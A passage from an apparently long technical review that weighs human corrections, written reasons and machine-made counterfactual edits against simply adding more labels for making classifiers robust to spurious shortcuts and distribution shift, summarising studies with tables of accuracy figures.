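The researchers used a cost ratio of one third because they paid $0.20 per altered question and assumed that a new one would cost $0.60. They did not know what the original questions had cost. If a new question cost $0.30, the ratio would be 0.67 and the advantage of altering questions would be small or absent. The MultiRC test also had only 260 questions, so a gain of 5% is 13 questions.

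Results were less consistent in a larger comparison. RoBERTa trained on 9,727 questions from the altered collection scored 76.5% on MultiRC, compared with 70.3% after training on BoolQ's own training set, which is about the same size. But it scored lower than the BoolQ-trained model on ordinary BoolQ questions (78.6% versus 86.1%) and on the experts' alterations (69.3% versus 71.1%). The gain in robustness at the smaller budget did not appear here. Training on both collections gave the best results on MultiRC (78.8%) and on the experts' alterations (76.4%), but used about twice as much data.

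Khashabi and colleagues note that their assumption about writing new questions may not hold if a team already has questions available. For existing film reviews, the cost ratio could be around 7 if the prices for restaurant reviews are a guide.

Editing may still be worthwhile when the ratio is above 1, because the value of an edit also varies. Models learned more from edited film reviews than from the same number of new ones, so edited reviews could be worth a higher price, though researchers have not measured how much higher. The case for editing sentence pairs is weaker, since Huang and colleagues found no advantage at equal numbers and each edit took about four minutes.

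### Labelling the model's mistakes

Some labels are also more useful than others. On the invented website, a random sample of 1,000 reviews includes only about one exception to the Spielberg shortcut. Suppose the classifier gets 5% of reviews wrong, including all the exceptions. If a team labelled only the reviews the classifier got wrong, about one label in 50 would go to an exception. That is 20 times the rate in a random sample, without any highlights or edits.

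Mistakes are hard to find before anyone has labelled the examples, so people often label the examples the model is least certain about instead. Lu and colleagues chose their second 50 reviews this way, and the extra labels alone raised accuracy on the new sources by 0.2 to 1.3 points. They did not compare this with labelling 50 random reviews. Choosing by uncertainty may also miss shortcuts, because a classifier that relies on Spielberg's name can be confident when it is wrong.

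Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, tested how much it helps to label a detector's mistakes in factory inspection. Their detector, PatchCore, stores features from small patches of photographs of normal products. It flags a new photograph if the features of any patch are too far from all those stored. When it flags a normal item by mistake, an inspector marks the photograph as normal and the system adds its patch features to the stored ones. The researchers call this a correction, but the inspector only labels the photograph and doesn't say which part of it matters.

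One study compared three ways of choosing toothbrush photographs to label and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The scores are AUCs, as in the chest X-ray study.

| Photographs labelled | Average number of labels | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.826 |
| Random | 12.6 | 0.901 |
| The detector's mistakes | 12.6 | 0.972 |
| All, adding every normal one | about 29 | 0.974 |

Labelling only the mistakes worked almost as well as labelling everything, at 43% of the cost. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the gain came from the added labelled data, and that their method is valuable because it obtains those labels cheaply. They do not claim that a correction improves a model more than an equivalent training example.

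The mix of photographs explains the result. Each pool contained about eight normal toothbrushes and 21 defective ones, and labelling a defective one hardly changed the detector. Of the 12.6 mistakes, 7.6 were normal toothbrushes, so the method found nearly all the normal ones. A random sample of the same size would include between three and four. When the researchers corrected only false alarms, 7.5 labels were enough to reach 0.972.

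But the simulation made finding mistakes easier than it would be in a factory. A program compared the detector's answers with the true labels and presented only the errors. A real inspector would also have to look at correctly flagged defects, and wouldn't see missed defects unless somebody checked the items that passed. The program also used the true labels of the normal photographs to set the alarm threshold. The 43% therefore leaves out some of the work, unless inspectors already review every alarm as part of their job, as Abbas and colleagues envision.

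Another experiment started with ten normal photographs of each of 15 products and compared the corrected detector with one trained on the full set of 60 to 391 photographs per product. Corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap between the ten-photograph detector and the fully trained one. They significantly improved the results for 12 products, but the number of labels they saved varied widely.

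| Product | AUC with 10 photographs | After corrections | Photographs reviewed | AUC with full training set | Photographs in full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal nut | 0.677 | 0.927 | 42 | 0.900 | 220 |
| Toothbrush | 0.732 | 0.904 | 12 | 0.826 | 60 |
| Screw | 0.467 | 0.671 | 90 | 0.870 | 320 |
| Capsule | 0.560 | 0.699 | 80 | 0.940 | 219 |

For metal nuts, a detector given ten photographs and 42 reviews did better than one given 220 ordinary training photographs. For capsules, a detector given 80 reviews still did much worse than one trained on ordinary photographs. When the detector already had its full training set, adding all the image patches from its false alarms significantly improved detection for four products and significantly worsened it for four others. Adding only the patches unlike those already stored worsened detection for one product.

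Reviewing the most uncertain mistakes first gave the same final accuracy as reviewing mistakes in random order. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from knowing that the detector is wrong, which an uncertainty score can't guarantee. All the test photographs showed the same products under the same conditions, so the experiment measures in-distribution accuracy. With data from a new source, labelling mistakes would have a second advantage, because the labels would also come from the distribution where the model has to work.

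## Comparisons across many models and training sets

Other studies of extra training data test many trained models to see how accuracy on unfamiliar data varies with the amount and source of their training data. These studies rarely include human corrections, but they provide a baseline for judging corrections by measuring what extra data can achieve alone. Most use image classifiers, because hundreds of them trained for the same task are publicly available.

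### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models trained to recognize the 1,000 classes of objects in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They used the original test and newer collections, including ImageNetV2, which was made by trying to repeat the original collection process. All the ordinary models did worse on ImageNetV2 than on the original test, but their original scores predicted their ImageNetV2 scores almost perfectly.

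A model may therefore do well on ImageNetV2 just because it is good at classifying photographs in general. To allow for this, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on the original test)

Here β is the accuracy on the new test expected of an ordinary model with the same accuracy on the original test, estimated from a line fitted to the ordinary models.

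For example, an ordinary model that scores 75% on ImageNet loses about 12 points on ImageNetV2, so β(75%) is 63%. If another model scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is 6 points. Suppose training on more photographs from the original source raises an ordinary model's scores to 80% and 69%, and β(80%) is also 69%. Its effective robustness is zero, but it classifies the ImageNetV2 photographs as well as the other model does, so a team that only wants accuracy on those photographs has no reason to prefer either one.

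High effective robustness can even accompany lower accuracy. One test scores models by their worst result across neighbouring video frames. On this test, models trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their accuracy averaged 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models without this training.

When Taori and colleagues trained on subsets of ImageNet, from one thirty-second to half of it, the larger subsets raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Much larger collections from other sources sometimes helped. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness was 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram images, 1.1 points for one that used a collection of 300 million images, and −0.2 points for another trained on that same collection. The gains were larger on some other tests, reaching 29.1 points on a set of paintings,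 sculptures and other renditions.

### Where the prediction fails

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended this work to more than 3,000 trained models and several other tasks. The table shows how well a straight line fits the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A value of 1 is a perfect fit.

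| Training data | New test | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | A repeat of the collection | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models without pretraining | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test with random noise added | 0.44 |

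Varying the training set from 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10 moved models along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, but did not shift the line. Models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the same line for satellite images but followed a different one for wildlife camera images. Miller and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ImageNet may make models better at handling varied camera angles, which helps with wildlife images but not with satellite images, which are taken from directly overhead.

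They explain the straight lines with a simple linear model. Suppose a classifier's average score is 2 standard deviations on the correct side of zero, giving it an accuracy of 97.7%. If the signal is 30% weaker in data from the new source and the noise is the same, the distance falls to 1.4 and accuracy to 91.9%. The same 30% applies to every classifier, so their accuracies fall on a line when converted to these distances. This holds only if any other change in the data is unrelated to what the classifiers learned.

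A reversed shortcut violates that condition. In the earlier two-feature example, the uncorrected classifier did better than the corrected one on the original source but far worse on the reversed test. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can also make the two accuracies move in opposite directions.

Miller and colleagues found one medical dataset where models' original scores barely predicted their scores on new data. The task was to detect tumours in tissue samples, and the new data came from a hospital with different staining and imaging. Models that scored 95% at the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. A team that suspects a strong shortcut in its own data therefore can't rely on the close fit seen on ImageNetV2.

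### Why CLIP was more robust

The first large exception to the ImageNet line was CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match 400 million images with their captions. It lost only about 6 points on ImageNetV2. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, the training captions, the wording of the class descriptions used in testing, and the loss, which rewards a model for pairing each image with the right caption.

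To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of models to match these photographs with their text and another to predict the usual class labels. The captions improved accuracy in some versions of the experiment but added no effective robustness, because both sets of models fell on roughly the same line relating standard accuracy to out-of-distribution accuracy.

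A further experiment removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. A network first learned from the images alone, then learned to classify using the 1.7 million images whose titles or descriptions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the new tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on every image and caption. The two had similar effective robustness.

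Changing the class descriptions helped no more than mixing in random guesses would, and training on ImageNet images alone with similar loss functions gave little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of images as the cause by citing the earlier experiments with parts of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. That left the source of the images, and they concluded that CLIP's more diverse training data made it robust.

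There is good evidence that captions and the loss don't explain the robustness, because the experiments varied them while keeping the images the same. The evidence against dataset size is weaker, since those experiments stopped at about a million images, far short of 400 million. Fang and colleagues also didn't vary diversity by itself. They showed that training on Flickr images chosen for having English text produces more robust models than training on ImageNet, and diversity is a plausible reason.

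### Smaller image collections

Few teams can collect 400 million images, so in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) combined smaller sources for 100 of the ImageNet classes. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of ResNet-50, a network from 2015. The new tests are ImageNetV2, sketches, other renditions and photographs chosen because an earlier model misclassified them.

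| Training images | Approximate number | Original test | Average of four new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| The same, plus OpenImages | 240,000 | 90.4 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes, plus LAION | 480,000 | 90.1 | 57.0 |
| Mixture of sources | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| Mixture plus YFCC | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |

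With 2.4 million images, the network was about as robust as a CLIP model of the same type trained on 400 million.

At 1.2 million images, the mixture did 15 points better on the new tests than the full ImageNet set and 5 points worse on the original test. The comparison isn't quite fair, because all the images in the mixture belong to the 100 classes in the test, while only about a tenth of those in the full ImageNet set do. But if the number of relevant images were the whole explanation, the mixture should have done better on the original test too, so the variety of sources probably also matters. Feuer and colleagues reported each model's best score on the new tests during training, so every result is somewhat better than a team could expect in practice.

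Human effort is hard to infer from the number of images, because the researchers checked more than 50,000 additional ImageNet-style photographs by hand, while programs assigned the labels for LAION and YFCC. Going from 42% to 70% therefore took far fewer than 2.4 million human labels.

The choice of network also made a large difference. Trained on the same 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, VGG-16 (2014) scored 25% on sketches and VOLO (2021) scored 55%. Transformers weren't always better, though. A small vision transformer trained on the largest mixture averaged 57.6% on the new tests, about 13 points below ResNet-50.

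### A few hundred exceptions

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied why pretraining helps text models avoid shortcuts. They trained models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, which targets the word-overlap shortcut. They also trained models on QQP to recognize pairs of questions with the same meaning, and tested them on PAWS, which contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

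| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT, base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT, large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa, base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa, large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

Pretraining raised accuracy on HANS by up to 27 points but barely helped on PAWS. The training data already contained some exceptions to the shortcuts these two datasets test. MNLI had 727 pairs, out of 393,000, in which every word of the second sentence appeared in the first but the second didn't follow from it. QQP had 247 exceptions among 364,000 pairs.

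Tu and colleagues tested whether the models depended on such examples by deleting the pairs that most contradicted the MNLI shortcut, starting with those that shared the most words. After they deleted 6.4% of the training data this way, most pretrained models did no better than chance on HANS. Deleting the same number of pairs at random did no harm. Pretraining had helped the models learn from rare exceptions, but it helped little once those exceptions were removed.

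The 727 clearest exceptions are about one in 540 pairs, far fewer than the one in ten that still left the two-feature classifier at 40%. A stronger pretrained model learns more from the same exceptions, which may also be why DeBERTa outscored even the corrected versions of BERT on reviews with altered punctuation. If a model can learn from so few exceptions, a small number of well-chosen labels may be able to replace a correction.

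The number of exceptions a model needs to see in training depends on the shortcut. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples like those in HANS and PAWS, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, whose sentences come from a few templates. On PAWS, the models reached only about 90%, even with all 11,990 examples. The 247 exceptions in QQP were probably too few for a pattern as varied as the one in PAWS.

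Some of the benefit came from longer training, which required no human effort. Accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. With longer training, BERT scored 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work. A correction may therefore look more valuable than it is if the baseline's training stops when accuracy on familiar data levels off.

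### When another source does harm

Training data from a new source can break a correlation, but it can also create one. If a team adds reviews from a second website where most reviews are negative, anything peculiar to that site, such as its formatting, will predict a negative label.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found that adding a second collection of training images can lower worst-group accuracy on chest X-rays. They used four public collections and nine labels, including one for images with no finding. For each label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second. They scored both networks on the worst of four groups, which were the positive and negative images from each of the two collections. Adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%), even though half of the groups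 came from it. When they kept the total number of images the same, accuracy fell in 51% of cases.

They attribute this to differences in disease rates between hospitals. Pneumonia is about five times as common in one collection (6.8% of images) as in another (1.3%). A network can also recognize the hospital easily. For two pairs of collections, it could tell which of the two an image came from with 99.6% accuracy, using only an 8 × 8 pixel patch at the centre.

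If the networks used this shortcut, they should have improved on patients who fit the pattern, such as sick patients from the hospital with more disease, and become less accurate on those who didn't. That happened in 37 of the 47 harmful cases. Adding many healthy patients may also have contributed, because it can make a network less likely to diagnose disease at any hospital. With a fixed cutoff, that alone would lower accuracy on sick patients. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was 16%, so the cutoffs were poor for rare diseases.

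One remedy is to drop images of patients without the disease until both sources have the same disease rate. This improved on the unbalanced combination in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but it beat training on one hospital alone in only 33 of those. Balancing worsened results in 26 of the 61 cases where the second source had already helped, probably because it discarded data. With the number of images held fixed, the balanced pair did worse than a single source in only 16% of cases. Adding a new source is therefore safer if its labels occur in about the same proportions as in the old one, or if the team can do without the images it would have to discard from the new source to make them match.

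### How robustness grows with the number of labels

Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, measured the benefit of more labels for search systems. Dense retrieval turns queries and passages into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how well their numbers match the query's. The researchers trained such systems on between 30,000 and 480,000 pairs of a query and a relevant passage. They tested the English systems on 18 datasets from other sources and fitted the loss with

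loss = (D/n)^η + δ

Here n is the number of pairs, δ is the loss that more data cannot remove, and D and η are constants. Each doubling of n reduces the rest of the loss by the same proportion, which is 43% if η is 0.8, the value found for a related test with deliberately manipulated passages.

The curve fitted the results from new sources with an R² of 0.998, but such a close fit is less impressive for a curve with three adjustable constants and only five training sizes. The more useful finding is that extra pairs improved performance more on new sources than on the original one, while larger models helped more on the original source.

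They also replaced the human annotations with automatic ones, using either a key sentence from the passage or a language model's output as the query. Performance on new sources improved with more data in the same way for every method. Human annotations gave the best results, but queries from language models came close. Those queries still relied on some human work, since one model had been trained on human annotations and the other wrote queries for passages that people had already marked as relevant.

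Liu and colleagues estimate that a training pair costs about $0.60, so going from 30,000 pairs to 480,000 would cost about $270,000. If generated queries are nearly as good, most of that cost is avoidable, and any correction for this task would have to compete with a much cheaper kind of extra data. The experiment didn't test whether a correction could do so, because it included none.

### Human knowledge about groups and causes

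People can also use what they know about a shortcut to decide which examples a model should learn from. In one common method, they label each example in a small set by group, using the same kind of groups used to calculate worst-group accuracy.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson built on this idea in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They first train a network on all the data as usual. They then replace only its last layer, which weighs the features from the earlier layers, with one trained on a smaller set in which every group is equally common. For instance, if the network has learned to recognize both birds and backgrounds, the second step trains it to rely on the birds. In the two-feature example, this would have the same effect as removing the spurious feature.

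The balanced set is typically much smaller than the training set, but the work of assembling it depends on how rare the rarest group is. On the invented website, one review in 1,000 is unfavourable and mentions Spielberg, so annotators would have to label about 50,000 randomly chosen reviews to find 50 of these. If they search for his name first, they only have to label about 500, since one in ten reviews that mention him is unfavourable. Knowing the shortcut therefore cuts the work by a factor of 100, and the annotators still provide only labels. If a program can't search for the shortcut, as with the background of a photograph, somebody also has to record that feature for each example.

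Retraining the last layer can only use features that reach it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard useful features in earlier layers. Using features from every layer significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes last-layer retraining as requiring a small dataset unaffected by spurious features, which again assumes that someone knows what those features are.

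Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, tried to learn about the shortcut from people who had not been told what it was. They showed crowd workers an example with its label and asked what else might explain the label. A program converted the written answers into numbers, so that similar explanations ended up close together. They then trained a classifier to minimize the loss on the worst-performing groups of examples with similar features and explanations. The trained classifier does not need explanations for new examples.

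In one experiment, workers were asked what had happened to each of 4,000 images of handwritten digits, of which about a tenth were upside down and another tenth partly erased. In the other, they read descriptions of 2,000 police stops in New York and suggested why each person had or had not been arrested. Four-fifths of these stops were in Manhattan, and the test used stops in Brooklyn. The experiments needed two written answers per example, or about 8,000 for the digits and 4,000 for the police stops. The table shows accuracy in percent for a simple linear classifier.

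| Training | Upside-down digits | Police stops in Brooklyn |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 43 | 60.5 |
| With workers' answers | 48 | 62 |
| With answers shuffled between examples | 42 | No gain |
| With the true hidden cause | 52 | Just under 4 points' gain |

The shuffled answers, which work like a placebo rationale, show that the content of the answers mattered, but for the police stops it isn't clear what that content was. Adding the words of the answers raised accuracy at guessing the borough from 61.3% to 64.8%, while adding only the arrest label raised it to 65.9%. The workers had seen that label, so their answers may have conveyed little more about location than the label did.

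Neither experiment tested how much the same effort would have helped if spent on more labels. Collecting 8,000 answers is a lot of work for a five-point gain on a task with 4,000 images, especially since, once a few workers had mentioned the problem, a program could have turned ordinary digits upside down without any more work from them.

A judgement about a word can affect far more data than an edit to one document, because it applies to every document that contains the word. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, had a program replace causal words in reviews with their opposites and reverse the labels. With about 50 causal words chosen by a person, a linear classifier did about as well as one trained with the 1,707 human edits from Kaushik and colleagues. Choosing 50 words takes minutes, while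 those edits took about 142 hours. The main tests used reviews that people had edited in the same way, so the result doesn't establish that 50 words would work as well on reviews from a new source.

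## Written reasons and machine-made corrections in large language models

Most of the classifiers in the earlier experiments could output only a label, so they could not learn directly from a written reason. A large language model reads and writes text, so a team can train it on the reason as well as the label. Such a model can also write the reason, edit the review or label it, usually for far less than an annotator would charge.

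Human edits to restaurant reviews cost about seven times as much as ratings, and a model that writes the edits could remove most of that disadvantage. But the same model could label new reviews instead, which would make extra training data cheaper too. In both cases, people would mostly be checking the model's work, so the comparison depends more on how often the model does each task correctly.

### Human reasons or more labels

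Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained six language models on reasons that people had written. The models had 140 million to 774 million parameters, which is small by current standards. (Alexis Ross is not the Ross who proposed the right-for-the-right-reasons loss.)

In one training pair, one sentence describes a couple playing in the tide with their young son, and the other describes the family sitting down for dinner. The label is "contradiction", and the written reason is that the family can't do both at once. The model learns to write the label before the reason, so at test time the reason can't influence the label. The reason can help only by changing what the model learns during training.

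The models with and without reasons trained on the same labelled pairs, but the data with reasons contained more text because each pair appeared twice, once with the label alone and once with the label and the reason. The researchers stopped training each model when its validation accuracy stopped improving. This reduces the effect of the difference but doesn't remove it, because Tu and colleagues had found that accuracy on HANS, the test of the word-overlap shortcut, kept rising after accuracy on familiar data levelled off.

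The experiment used training sets of 1,000 to 100,000 pairs, so it also shows the effect of adding more labels. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over five runs, on the sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues' workers edited.

| Model | 1,000 labels | 1,000 labels with reasons | 2,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 57.8 | 58.8 | 63.1 |
| T5-base | 63.4 | 64.9 | 67.6 |
| GPT2-medium | 48.8 | 49.6 | 54.9 |
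| BART-large | 71.2 | 73.0 | 73.0 |
| T5-large | 71.1 | 71.7 | 73.6 |
| GPT2-large | 52.0 | 53.3 | 58.5 |

Reasons helped every model a little, but 1,500 more labels helped five of the six considerably more. For the sixth, BART-large, the two helped equally. The pay in *WANLI* implies 19 seconds per pair, so 1,500 labels would take 7.9 hours, and writing 1,000 reasons would be a better use of time for BART-large only if each took under 29 seconds. If accuracy rises evenly between 1,000 and 2,500 labels, the limit for the other models is roughly four to ten seconds, which is too short for almost anyone to write a sentence of explanation.

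Ross and colleagues also picked out 333 ordinary test pairs whose words suggested the wrong label. In the training data, for example, pairs containing "sleeping" are usually labeled as contradictions, so a pair that contains the word but has another label would count as hard. With 1,000 training pairs, adding reasons raised accuracy on the hard pairs by 1.4 to 3.6 points in the BART and GPT-2 models. Increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 2,500 raised accuracy on those pairs by 3.5 to 8.7 points in the same models.

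With more data, adding reasons often lowered accuracy. At 10,000 pairs, BART-base's accuracy on the hard pairs fell from 71.1% to 66.6%, and T5-base lost between 1.7 and 3.5 points at every data size from 2,500 pairs upwards. Larger models generally gained more or lost less than smaller ones in the same family. BART-large showed no clear loss on the hard pairs at any data size.

GPT2-large benefited much more from reasons on HANS, where they raised its score by 2.1 to 3.4 points at every training size. The model scored 56.1% with 1,000 pairs and reasons, compared with 55.3% with 100,000 pairs and labels alone. The theory predicts this pattern when more data from the same source repeats the same correlation. But guessing gives 50% on HANS, so the model had barely overcome the shortcut. Reasons also lowered T5-base's HANS score by 2.2 to 4.6 points at most sizes.

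The researchers repeated the experiment on multiple-choice questions that require common sense. Gains on the hard questions were about the size of the measurement uncertainty, except for a gain of 3.7 points for T5-base with 1,000 questions. The gains may have been small because these questions offered few shortcuts. The method that found 3,496 suspicious features in the sentence pairs found only 43 in the questions.

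### Reasons attached to the wrong example

Shuffling written reasons so that each is attached to the wrong pair provides a simple placebo test. Ross and colleagues did this with BART-large and 1,000 pairs. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on labels alone.

| Test | Original reasons | Shuffled reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | +1.1 | −0.6 |
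| Edited pairs | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| Hard pairs | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| HANS | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Shuffled reasons made the model perform worse than giving it no reasons on every test except HANS, where both changes were small. The benefit therefore came from what people wrote, not from the extra output or the repeated examples. In several of the tests with highlighted words, by contrast, random words did nearly as well as the words people chose.

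The kind of reason also mattered. For the common-sense questions, annotators had explained both why the right answer was right and why the others were wrong. With 1,000 questions, explanations of the right answer raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of the wrong answers lowered it by 4.1 and the two combined lowered it by 2.3. The explanations of wrong answers were about twice as long, but cutting them to the same maximum length didn't help. Asking annotators for fuller reasons could therefore make a model worse.

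### When a model writes the reasons

Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, gave Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo the correct labels for examples from 34 Chinese datasets and had it write 252,507 reasons explaining them. Three language models voted on whether each original label was right, annotators reviewed the disputed ones, and the researchers filtered and revised the finished reasons. Label errors were especially harmful because a model wrote rambling, incoherent reasons when asked to justify a wrong label.

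They trained Qwen1.5 models of four sizes and compared several ways of using the reasons. A reason is much longer than a label, which creates a problem for ordinary training. If the label has two tokens and the reason has 98, the label contributes only 2% of the tokens in the average loss, and the model mostly learns to write reasons. The researchers' remedy, called Align, averages the two separately and adds them:

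loss = average loss per label token + average loss per reason token

The label then counts as much as the reason, however long the reason is. Here are the average scores on five tasks that the models had trained on.

| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 73.4 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Reason before the label | 61.3 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Reason after the label | 68.1 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
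| Reasons and labels as separate examples, one average | 70.5 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Align | 77.0 | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Only Align beat labels alone at every size. Putting the reason after the label was worse throughout. Ross and colleagues used a similar format, although they also included each example without its reason. Some of the harm they found with larger training sets may therefore come from the balance of the loss rather than the reasons.

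Writing the reason first was worse still. To find out why, annotators examined 400 cases in which a 7-billion-parameter model was right when it answered immediately but wrong when it reasoned first. Most of the errors were misreadings of the text, and few were failures of logic. A model that comments on every part of a passage has more chances to misunderstand one of them. Reasoning first did less harm in larger models, and it slightly helped models of 7 billion parameters or more that had not had this training.

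The experiment on unfamiliar data trained each model, except the 72-billion-parameter one, on all tasks but one and tested it on the task left out. The 72-billion-parameter model had none of this training. The next table gives the scores.

| Unseen task | 0.5B: labels | 0.5B: Align | 1.8B: labels | 1.8B: Align | 7B: labels | 7B: Align | 72B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 28.2 | 39.4 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 80.0 |
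| Stance | 44.5 | 51.0 | 67.8 | 74.3 | 87.0 | 89.4 | 89.2 |
| Chinese linguistics | 26.9 | 41.1 | 43.5 | 47.1 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 58.2 |
| Reading with common sense | 43.6 | 44.2 | 56.7 | 59.2 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 84.6 |

Align was ahead in all 12 comparisons, but its average lead fell from 8.1 points in the smallest model to 4.2 and then 1.1 in the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a lead of one point may be due to chance. Shi and colleagues emphasize that the 7-billion-parameter model rivals one ten times its size. Most of that performance comes from the labels, since the model trained on labels alone already beat the larger one on reading comprehension and came within about two points of it on stance.

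Both setups used the same documents and labels, but Align also trained on the text of the reasons. A stronger model wrote that text, so the smaller models may have picked up some of its general knowledge of Chinese along with the explanations. A fair comparison would have used the same amount of compute to have Hunyuan-turbo label more documents, but the experiment did not include one. Training on shuffled reasons would also have shown whether each reason had to match its example.

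### Nineteen unfamiliar datasets

In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) tested models that give reasons on a much wider range of new data. Their 19 datasets covered sentence pairs, fact checking, and the detection of false statements in machine-written summaries. They compared different sources of training examples and how many examples a model needs. The study can't show whether reasons work better than labels alone, because every model in it was trained with reasons.

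The two source datasets were e-SNLI, which has human-written reasons, and e-FEVER, a version of the fact-checking dataset FEVER with reasons written by GPT-3. The researchers trained T5-Large and OLMo-7B on up to 128 examples per label or on the full datasets. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the 19 datasets.

| Model and training set | Human reasons (e-SNLI) | GPT-3 reasons (e-FEVER) |
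|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, full set | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| OLMo-7B, 128 examples per label | 55.7 | 63.2 |

The e-FEVER documents could have produced the whole difference, so it doesn't show that GPT-3's reasons were better. These documents are about three times as long and come from a different task, one closer to the fact checking and summaries in the tests. OLMo's largest leads with e-FEVER were on those two tasks, at 9.0 and 8.5 points, compared with 6.0 on sentence pairs.

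OLMo did nearly as well when trained on 128 e-FEVER examples per label, a few hundred in total, as when trained on all of them. Choosing the examples carefully was no more reliable than choosing them at random. With e-SNLI, training on the full set made OLMo's explanations worse. One explanation of a claim about the band Guns N' Roses read "Guns is hard to form a hard hard hard hard." Human raters gave the explanations 0.41 out of 1 after training on the full set, compared with 0.64 after training on 128 examples per label.

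Yang and colleagues also used a program to discard training examples with poor explanations. Models trained on the rest wrote better explanations, by automatic measures, but their labels were hardly more accurate on new data. Across models, those with better explanations did tend to have more accurate labels. Part of that link comes from the scoring method, because the program scored each explanation against the correct label, and a model that chooses the wrong label usually writes an explanation that supports the wrong conclusion.

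### Edits that a model writes and checks

Machine-written edits have improved greatly since 2020, when none of the four automatic systems that Kaushik and colleagues tried matched human edits of film reviews on any new source. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) describe iFlip, a system in which a language model edits a text to fit a different label and a trained classifier then labels the result. If the classifier doesn't assign the intended label, the language model receives feedback and tries again, up to five times. The feedback may be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that influenced it most, or written criticism.

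They trained classifiers on original examples alone, on originals plus human edits, and on originals plus iFlip's edits. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy, in percent, on data from new sources when Llama 3.3 70B wrote iFlip's edits. The last column gives the range across six kinds of feedback.

| Test data | No edits | Human edits | iFlip's edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 75.0 | 89.5 | 88.3–88.9 |
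| Film-review sentences | 67.4 | 85.6 | 82.8–84.4 |
| MNLI, after edits to first sentences | 34.9 | 37.5 | 31.0–33.0 |
| MNLI, after edits to second sentences | 34.9 | 52.1 | 33.4–37.4 |

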